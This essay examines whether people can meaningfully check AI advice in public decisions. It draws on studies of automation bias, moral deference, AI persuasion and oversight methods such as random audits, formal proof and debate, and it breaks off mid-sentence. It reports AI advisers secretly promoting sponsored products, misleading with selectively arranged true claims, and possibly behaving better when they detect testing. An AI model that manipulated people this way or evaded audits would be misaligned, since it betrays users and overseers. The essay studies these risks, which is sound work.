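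Experts can also be swayed by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions actually came from the researchers, and a hospital might soon stop using a real product that was wrong so often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that expertise helped people distinguish between cases, but AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before saying yes as much for experts as for novices.

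Effort also affects how much people defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. Some even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

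*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found them almost indistinguishable. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a doctor can ignore an AI without examining what it wrote, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have caught its mistakes. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

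### Advice, deference, delegation and nominal approval

How much judgment a person gives up when she doesn't examine an AI's work depends on how she relies on that work. The critic overlooks this in the second premise by treating all unexamined AI work alike.

Someone who treats an AI's conclusion as *advice* weighs it together with everything else she knows and may reject it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defends a version of this approach, called the total evidence view, for AI systems with a proven record. According to the rival view, preemptionism, the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange objects that users who let the output replace their reasons would have trouble noticing when the system went wrong, since AI can be opaque and its failures may not look like failures. He accepts that his alternative is demanding in practice, which is a serious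 drawback when time is short.

With *moral deference*, she takes the AI's word on a moral question. She may have judged that the adviser is reliable, but she has not judged the question itself. It is not always clear whether people are using AI as an adviser or deferring to it. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice influenced people just as much without an argument. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations influenced people less when they came without reasoning. With reasoning, they had about as much influence as social pressure from other people. The researchers think participants took the AI's arguments into their own reasoning, which would mean they were using it as an adviser. Yet in interviews, many participants also mentioned the AI's superior intellect, which sounds more like deference.

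With *delegation within set limits*, people decide beforehand what the system may decide. A parliament could let an AI system adjust the permitted dose of the ageing drug between 5 and 10 milligrams as safety data arrive, provided it publishes every change and stops if deaths rise above a set number. Parliament would still have weighed the range, the purpose and the conditions for stopping.

*Nominal approval* is sign-off by someone who has not examined the matter enough to have had a reason to refuse. The second premise is right about nominal approval, largely right about deference, and wrong about advice. With delegation, it is right about the dose but wrong about the limits, so a lot depends on how tight those limits are. A parliament that told an AI system to "do whatever is best for public health", for example, would have delegated almost everything.

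All four can end in the same signature. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the person would have noticed and refused a bad recommendation. Anthropic's dangerous command tested this, and a government could do the same by planting bad recommendations among its officials' real ones. The government would also have to count how often officials refuse good recommendations, since an official who refused everything would catch every bad one. An official is exercising judgment if they refuse, say, 60% of the bad recommendations and 5% of the good ones, but not if they refuse 5% of both.

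Examiners have no agreed list of right answers to moral questions, so they have to judge a recommendation "bad" by the official's own standards. For example, they could plant one that breaks a principle she has publicly endorsed.

### A patient, a minister and a legislature

A patient whose doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure usually can't tell whether another drug would suit her better. If the doctor made a subtle mistake, she would take the pills anyway. But she would notice if they made her too dizzy to work, and she would refuse an operation for something that didn't bother her. So she can judge whether a treatment fits what she wants, but not whether the pharmacology is right. A pharmacist or a second doctor may catch some of what she misses.

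A minister who signs a civil servant's brief is in a similar position. Suppose the brief recommends offering the ageing drug from the age of 60. She would probably have noticed if it had recommended 85, because she knows what her party promised voters, but probably not if it recommended 60 only because somebody had mistyped a pension forecast. If she signs 40 briefs in a four-hour evening, she has six minutes for each. She might exercise real judgment over a brief on pensions and only nominally approve the next one, on laboratory standards.

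A legislature that adopts an AI-drafted code has a harder task. Suppose the code has 2,000 clauses on ageing drugs. Twenty committees could take 100 clauses each, spend 15 minutes on each clause and finish in 25 hours. They might well catch a clause that lets insurers charge people more for refusing the drug. But two clauses that look harmless separately may do damage together, and 2,000 clauses make almost two million pairs. For example, one clause might create a public register of everybody's biological age, and another, 200 pages later, might allow employers to consult public registers.

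A code drafted by people would have just as many pairs, but its drafters might have spent years arguing about how the parts fit together, and outsiders would have had years to read the drafts. If the AI produced the code in an afternoon and the legislature adopted it within a month, neither would have happened.

The test can apply to the whole system of scrutiny rather than to each legislator. Most members of parliament don't read most bills in full, and rely on committees, opposition parties, journalists and affected groups to find what is wrong with them. If any of these would have found the damaging pair of clauses in time for parliament to refuse the code, parliament's approval was more than nominal. This system can work quickly, but its speed is limited by how fast people with a reason to look for faults can find them.

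*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* means that a system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. *Tracing* means that its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood and could influence it. An AI-drafted legal code might do everything citizens would want, and so meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if nobody understood how its clauses worked together.

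### Whether people have to understand what binds them

The third premise is about political authority. A version of it appears in the work of the philosopher John Danaher, who uses the term "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Humans may still sign off on every decision in such a system.

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the room for both. He illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any free shelf space, so workers can find products only by following its directions. Everyone understands that the system is meant to be efficient, but nobody could run the warehouse without the software. Danaher fears that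 a series of individually sensible improvements could make public decisions similarly dependent on systems people don't understand.

People might accept this if the decisions were good enough. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends both on results and on how people reach them, and he admits that algorithms have benefits. They could, for example, help an understaffed tax office find evaders, perhaps with less prejudice than its staff. But he thinks it isn't enough to tell citizens that a system usually gets good results, because if the state is going to coerce them while treating them as moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every technical detail.

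Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some algorithms are too complex to review, and reviewing the others takes experts whose work ordinary citizens can't check. Giving citizens their own AI assistants might make things worse. He notes that in chess teams of humans and computers, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. If the people who defer most to the computer do best, such teams do little to preserve human judgment.

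*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity removes legitimacy when it leads to violations of people's rights and of what public authorities owe them, but not by itself. On this view, a citizen denied the ageing drug by a secret formula has a complaint if she can't find out why or appeal. If she can do both, it matters less that she couldn't have worked out the formula herself.

### When following someone else is justified

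The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority could be justified even though it requires people to set aside their own judgment. In *The Problem of Authority*, he discusses two conditions. Under the *normal justification thesis*, a person should follow an authority if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by deciding for herself. The *independence condition* adds that acting on those reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for herself.

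Rules about which side of the road to drive on easily meet both conditions. A maximum dose for an ageing drug set by an AI system might also meet them, if the system's safety estimates are more accurate than anybody else's. The limit could then have authority over people who had not weighed the reasons for it themselves. If Raz is right, the critic's third premise is too strong.

However, the independence condition keeps part of the premise. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if an adviser could choose slightly better. A society might feel the same about how long its members should live, or about whether to create digital minds. People disagree about how many such matters there are.

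The normal justification thesis is also hard to apply to moral questions. Nobody has a test for moral answers, so the thesis could be true of a particular AI system without anybody being able to tell.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. For example, a committee of economists might write a better tax law than parliament, but citizens would have good reason to object if it started collecting the tax, because having better answers does not give the committee the right to decide. The same would be true of an AI system, however wise, unless citizens or their representatives had given it the task.

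### Moral deference

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, is among the best-known critics of moral deference. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, and she might not know what to think about eggs or leather.

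*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises Hills' view of moral understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions. According to *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass*, she thinks a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't merely have access to one. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses other possible objections to deference, including that it may damage a person's character.

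This matters for collective decisions because people have to apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Citizens might accept an AI's rule that the drug should go first to whoever has had the fewest healthy years. If a new illness made the wording ambiguous, they would need some idea of the rule's purpose to apply it. Otherwise they would have to go back to the AI for every unclear case.

The philosophy blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that deferring can be less than ideal without being bad. Ignoring reliable advice doesn't give anyone understanding, and Eleanor could accept her friend's answer now and work out the reasons later. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also disputes Hills' account, arguing that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong and that first-hand experience helps people acquire it. If so, an AI's explanation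 may give people less understanding than spending time with the people the decision affects.

David Enoch makes a more forceful reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If someone's decision could wrong other people and she knows that an adviser is more likely to be right, she puts those people at greater risk by relying on her own judgment. Enoch argues that doing so for the sake of her own moral understanding would be self-indulgent.

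Suppose a health minister faces 100 moral decisions. She would get 80 right on her own and 95 right by following an AI adviser. If she decides for herself, she makes 15 more mistakes, and patients suffer for them. This is a powerful argument for deference in politics, where mistakes often harm people other than those who made them.

But the minister needs good evidence for the figure of 95, which nobody can currently give her. It also matters whether countries make the same mistakes. Ministers in a hundred countries who each think for themselves will make different mistakes, so one country can learn from another. If they all follow the same AI adviser, every country will get the same five answers wrong, and none will have a better example to learn from.

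### Human delegates and machine delegates

A defender of fast deliberation can point out that people already delegate most public judgment. Hardly anybody examines the safety rules for lifts, the composition of vaccines or the central bank's interest rate. If a settlement had authority only when the people it bound had weighed it themselves, most existing law would have none. The critic's third premise allows for delegation to officials answerable to the public, but those officials rely on experts they can't fully check. Danaher accepts that this happens, though he calls it a compromise and thinks people should probably overcome it if they can.

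The critic can answer that human delegates can be questioned, replaced and understood. A parliamentary committee can summon the official who drafted the drug rules and ask why she chose 60. Voters who dislike the result can remove her minister. She also lives under the rules she writes and has parents of her own, so people have a fair idea of what she cares about and what she might be tempted to do.

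Every citizen could question an AI system about the drug rules at any hour, for as long as they liked, which no civil servant could manage. But the system's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the recommendation. Danaher notes that even the programmers of machine-learning systems often can't tell exactly why those systems produce an output. Human experts have this problem too. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why.

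An AI system could be easier to replace than an official because it has no contract or pension. But every alternative available to a country may come from the same few companies and make similar mistakes, and the country may no longer employ anyone who could do the work in the meantime. Whether people can understand AI systems well enough, and check those whose makers have a stake in the answer, depends on methods that are still being developed.

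So the reply refutes the view that delegation is always illegitimate, but it doesn't show that a legislature can treat an AI system like a civil servant. The arrangements that make civil servants answerable took a long time to build and depend partly on civil servants being human.

### Losing the skill to judge

Even good delegation may leave people worse at judging for themselves. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people develop moral skill through practice, much as craft workers do. If machines take over the tasks that provide this practice, such as caring for a sick parent or deciding whether to use force, people may never become good at moral judgment. An official who could have caught a cruel rule in her first month might also miss it after five years of approving good rules that a machine recommended.

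Studies of other skills give this argument some support. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. But maths and endoscopy have right answers that people can check, and neither study tested moral judgment.

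Vallor also thinks that technology could improve moral skill, and the history of calculators gives some reason for hope. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* notes that calculators and spreadsheets made work much more efficient without a similar loss of knowledge. It argues that this is because a calculator takes over a narrow task, such as long division, and leaves the reasoning to the student, whereas students can use generative AI to avoid the reasoning altogether. A minister who lets an AI decide what is fair may therefore lose much more skill than one who only lets it add up pension costs.

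Officials could also keep practising making decisions themselves. An office that receives 1,000 AI recommendations a week could pick 20 of those cases at random and have people decide them before seeing the AI's answer. At two hours each, that would take one person a working week. It would maintain some skill and show how often people and the AI disagree.

### Gradual disempowerment

Practice won't help much if people have skill but no influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control over society without any AI system seizing power. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. Each change could seem sensible when it happens, and the changes could reinforce one another. For example, companies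 that earn more by using AI might use the money to lobby governments for laws that favor more automation.

This could happen to deliberation too. One country's ministry might take three months to examine each AI recommendation, while a rival's approves them in a day and attracts the drug companies. Under pressure, the slower ministry cuts its review to a month, then a week. Nobody decides that people should stop judging, and the minister can still refuse a recommendation, but refusing loses the country more business each year.

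One reply is that institutions also serve people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments court them because they vote. Laws and constitutions protect others who have little economic power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in states that still depend on millions of workers, most of whom expect to grow old. Nobody knows how well voting rights would hold up in a state that needed hardly any workers or soldiers. The argument is also theoretical, and it includes no measurement of how quickly influence would shift or whether people would notice in time to reverse the shift.

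People could at least watch for signs that judgment is passing to machines. If a minister has been free to refuse AI recommendations for ten years but never has, the advice may have been excellent, or refusing may have become too risky to consider. Her record of approvals would look the same in both cases. Giving her a deliberately bad recommendation could show whether she still notices mistakes, but she would also need to be able to refuse a real one without losing her job.

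## Whether people can check advice from the systems that create the options

A health minister who wants to refuse a recommendation needs reasons, and she may have to get them from the company whose product she is judging. Suppose the company that designed the ageing drug also makes the AI system that advises her ministry. The company earns more if she says yes, and its system chooses which facts and alternatives she sees. Even if everyone at the company is honest, a model that missed a danger when it designed the drug may well miss it again when it assesses the drug.

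Drug companies already run trials of their own products, and one safeguard is that regulators have their own staff examine the data. That safeguard weakens if the staff use the company's AI to do it. Suppose the model that designed the drug misses one dangerous side effect in ten. If the regulator's staff also miss one in ten, independently of the model, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the same model does both jobs, nearly one in ten could be missed.

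A shared model and a shared owner create different problems. Two rival companies may build their products on the same underlying model, so the products make the same mistakes even though neither company profits from the other's sales. A single company may also own two very different models, which make different mistakes, but the company still wants people to accept the options.

### A true report with something missing

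Suppose a panel of 100 citizens advises the minister. The company's AI offers them two plans: sell the drug to everyone over 40, or ban it. It tells them truthfully how much healthy life the drug added in trials, what it would cost in pensions, and how many people want it. After three months of careful discussion, the panel votes 65 to 35 to sell the drug.

The AI did not mention a third plan, a ten-year licence for people over 60 with a register of everyone who takes the drug. If it had, the members would have ranked the three plans like this:

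| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Licence for over-60s | Sale from 40 | Ban |
| 35 | Ban | Licence for over-60s | Sale from 40 |
| 20 | Sale from 40 | Licence for over-60s | Ban |

The licence would have beaten the ban by 65 votes to 35, and it would have beaten sale from 40 by 80 to 20. The panel therefore chose sale from 40 even though four-fifths of its members would have preferred the licence, which they never saw. A fact-checker could check every line of the AI's report and find nothing wrong. The members also examined everything they had, so their approval was not just a formality.

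An adviser can omit options without being dishonest, because every adviser has to leave out most of them. Tessler and colleagues explain that the Habermas Machine might write 32 candidate statements and show a group only the one or few it predicts the group will like best. If the machine's owner had it pick the most profitable statements instead, the group would see much the same thing on its screen.

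*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an adviser with something to sell can steer people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

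| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

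What the chatbot wrote about the books strongly affected people's choices, but the order of the books had little effect. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which suggests that knowing who owns her adviser isn't enough to protect a minister. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered everyone a second chance to swap their book for a dollar, only about 5% more of the people in the persuasion groups took the money.

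The stakes were tiny, though. Only about a third of the readers preferred their book to a dollar, and people would presumably look harder at a drug that millions might take for decades.

### AI against champion debaters

The book buyers had no strong reason to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders on political views, which people tend to hold more firmly. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

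In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The 56 debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back to train against the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

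| Human persuaders | How far they moved people's ratings | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

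The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

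An AI adviser could speed up a panel's deliberation because it works quickly, but that speed is also what makes it so persuasive. The panel could limit how much the adviser writes and how fast, but it would then lose some of the time it had saved.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. That might reassure people in a country that reviews its decisions every year, but a panel that votes the week after talking to its adviser would do so while the effect was still strong.

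The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and nobody argued the other side. Canvassers may be more persuasive in person, and a panel member may trust her own doctor more than any chatbot. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also use persuasion to correct mistaken beliefs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

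In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI is better at correcting people than at misleading them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, average belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

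Of the people who heard the case against, 16% lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while only 7% of those who heard the case for it raised theirs by as much. After another conversation with an AI corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had been misled and could correct them immediately. Outside an experiment, somebody has to discover the deception first and then get the same people to listen.

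In another of the experiments, Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without that instruction, and was still about as good at reducing belief. The 4.6 points are troubling because they came mostly from true statements that the AI had selected or arranged to mislead. A rule against false statements would not have helped the panel that never heard about the licence for over-60s.

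### Whether defence is harder than attack

Wei Dai argued in 2018 that people will find it easier to train AI to manipulate others than to defend them against manipulation. A developer can easily measure a manipulator's success by checking whether the target has adopted the belief or taken the action the developer wanted. To train a defender, a developer would need to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear way to do that. People could avoid all manipulation by cutting off contact with everyone, but Dai thought this would badly damage their moral development.

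The donation experiment illustrates the first half of his argument. The result of each conversation was an amount in pence, the kind of score a developer needs to train a more persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations, partly because others could use the full set, matched with its results, to train such a system.

The experiment with the accuracy instruction counts somewhat against Dai, since a short instruction removed most of the harm and little of the benefit. But the instruction works only if whoever runs the AI includes it, and Dai was worried about people who use AI against others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that competition will favour honest models because customers will prefer them. The book experiment makes me doubt this, because chatbot users were more satisfied than search engine users, even when the chatbot was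 secretly promoting books.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people might become stubborn and dismiss good arguments along with bad ones because they know an AI can argue for anything. A panel that did this would be hard to manipulate, but AI advice would no longer save it any time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

People don't always have to repeat an AI's work to check it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it in a minute. If checking work is generally this much easier than producing it, people might keep control of systems that work far faster than they do.

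*Formal proof* is the purest example. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by a model it had not released. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI gave a slightly different figure, saying about half of the results lacked full verification.

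OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that no computer has checked.

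Checking those proofs may well take longer than producing them. An average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If a human expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, all 722 would take almost 28 years of work. With Lean, checking can take less time than producing. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, then 17 hours writing it formally and verifying it, according to Mint.

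Formal proof fails as a check when the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. For example, a computer might prove that a dosing rule never gives a patient more than 10 milligrams of the ageing drug a day. The proof would be valid, but the patient could still take 20 if two products contained the drug and the rule applied to each one separately. Somebody who knows about patients has to read the statement and its assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof.

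A proof can also be correct but of little use to people. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. People who can't follow a proof may know that the result is true but be unable to build on it.

OpenAI also chose which results people saw. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Lean can confirm every published proof, but that doesn't show how often the model fails.

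### Random checks

Most advice to a government can't be written in Lean, so people have to check it themselves, which they can do by examining a random sample. Suppose 2% of an AI's recommendations are seriously wrong and an auditor examines 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 is seriously wrong is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so she has about an 87% chance of coming across at least one that is.

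That assumes she recognises a bad recommendation when she sees it. If *b* is the share of bad recommendations, *r* the chance that she recognises one and *n* the number she examines, her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *br*)ⁿ.

If she recognises half of them, her chance falls from 87% to 63%. If she does only as well as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, her chance falls to 24%. A country could easily mistake a clean report from a poor auditor for evidence that the system is safe.

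Even a perfect auditor can't conclude much from 100 clean results. If 3% of the recommendations were bad, she would still have almost a 5% chance of finding none. If one in 10,000 would cause a disaster, she would have only a 1% chance of finding one in 100 checks.

Like the official with 1,000 recommendations a day, the auditor can learn whether to keep using the system but will miss most of its individual mistakes, which is tolerable for decisions people can undo.

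The sample also has to be random and secret. A company that knew which recommendations the auditor would examine could take special care with them, and an AI that could tell when it was being tested might behave better during the test.

### Human review at a software company

Programmers already have to check more AI work than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are changes submitted for review.

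By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. But only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote review comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew by about two-thirds, while the number nobody looked at grew ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start of that period, reviewers commented on about 39 and nobody looked at 11. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, of which reviewers commented on about 65 and nobody looked at 99.

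The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes did not seem to need an unusual number of bug fixes soon afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But their measures don't capture outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

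*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public software projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from the group whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, which the researchers call "fleet operators".

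AI can help reviewers too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed the most attention. But the results don't show that AI review solves the problem of volume, and reviewers often spend extra time checking the AI's comments.

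A government could end up like this company without anybody choosing it. Its officials might examine more recommendations each year while the number that nobody examined grew much faster. A software company can usually reverse a bad change once it causes trouble, but a health ministry might not discover for twenty years that it approved a harmful drug.

### Dividing a report among many people

A panel can check more if its members divide the work. For example, forty pairs of citizens could each check ten pages of a 400-page report on the ageing drug, then pass a short summary to a smaller group. An AI mediator might combine statements from many small discussion groups in a similar way, but here the citizens are looking for mistakes.

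The parts have to be small enough for people to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had longer pull requests to read, and more of them. But parts can also be too small. Users of Claude Code rejected plans for whole tasks far more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan makes it easier to tell whether the AI is doing what they want.

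The method fails when the mistake is in how the parts fit together. If the chapter on pensions assumes that 20% of people over 60 will take the drug and the chapter on health assumes 60%, a pair that reads only one chapter can't notice the conflict, even if the arithmetic in each is perfect. The panel could ask a few members to follow one number through the whole report instead of reading a chapter. It should also be wary of letting the company's AI divide up the report, because whoever divides it can separate two facts that look alarming together.

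### Opposed advisers before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes another approach, in which two AI systems argue and each tries to convince a human judge. Each system therefore has a reason to expose the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge can concentrate on that point.

Suppose the company's AI claims that the ageing drug won't raise pension costs, and its opponent replies that this is true only if people retire at 72. The judge can look up the legal retirement age, find that it is 67, and catch the mistake in five minutes without reading the other 399 pages.

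In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether people can check AI advice, using questions about stories that the AI debaters could read and the human judges couldn't. The judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The judges had some reliable evidence, because the debaters could quote from the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real.

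The correction in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues was a little like a debate, since people heard one AI make a case and another rebut it. But the researchers told them that the first AI had misled them, whereas a judge in a real debate would not be told which side was misleading.

Debate fails when the judge can't settle the point in dispute. She may then side with whoever argues more fluently or makes more claims. If each debater made 37 claims, the AI's average per conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, she would have 74 to consider. A length limit would help, as would requiring each side to base its case on a few claims she can check.

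Debate also fails if neither debater raises the problem. Two copies of the same model may both overlook a side effect, and two systems from the same company may both leave out the option of a licence for over-60s. The judge could then hear an honest argument about whether to allow sale or ban it without learning that another option existed.

### Checking questions of value

All these methods help less with moral questions, such as whether people over 80 should wait for the ageing drug, because moral philosophy has no agreed test for its answers.

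The proof checker Lean can confirm that if people who have had a fair share of life should wait, and people over 80 have had a fair share, then people over 80 should wait. But people were arguing about whether the two assumptions are true, which Lean can't establish.

Random checks depend on an auditor who can recognise mistakes. Suppose two careful people examine the same 100 recommendations about who should get the drug first, and each rejects ten, with no overlap. The AI may have made 20 mistakes or none, and examining more recommendations won't reveal which. The disagreement is still useful because the panel now knows which 20 recommendations to discuss.

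Dividing the work may help most, because it can separate facts from values. If advisers and computers can check 980 of a report's 1,000 claims, the panel can spend nearly all its time on the 20 that depend on what people care about. But a value judgment can look like a fact. "The most efficient age to start treatment is 45" sounds like a medical finding, but it may depend on counting a year of life at 50 the same as a year at 90. If the company's AI sorts the claims, it could put this one among the 980 left to advisers and computers.

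Debate can at least expose such hidden judgments, because an opponent has an incentive to point them out. It can also show the panel whom a rule would hurt. But the panel's verdict in such a debate doesn't show that the winning side was right the way checking a quotation can.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI's record on questions people can check might lead them to trust it on questions they can't. This is reasonable if the AI's only problem is a lack of ability, but much less so if its owner has an interest in the answer. An AI could be right about every theorem, because its owner doesn't care which theorems are true, and still give biased advice about a drug its owner sells. A better guide would be its record on checkable questions where its owner stood to gain from one answer, such as forecasts of side effects from the owner's earlier drugs.

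### Advisers from separate makers

The obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is a second opinion from someone else. How much it helps depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of serious flaws. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the chance that both miss a given flaw is

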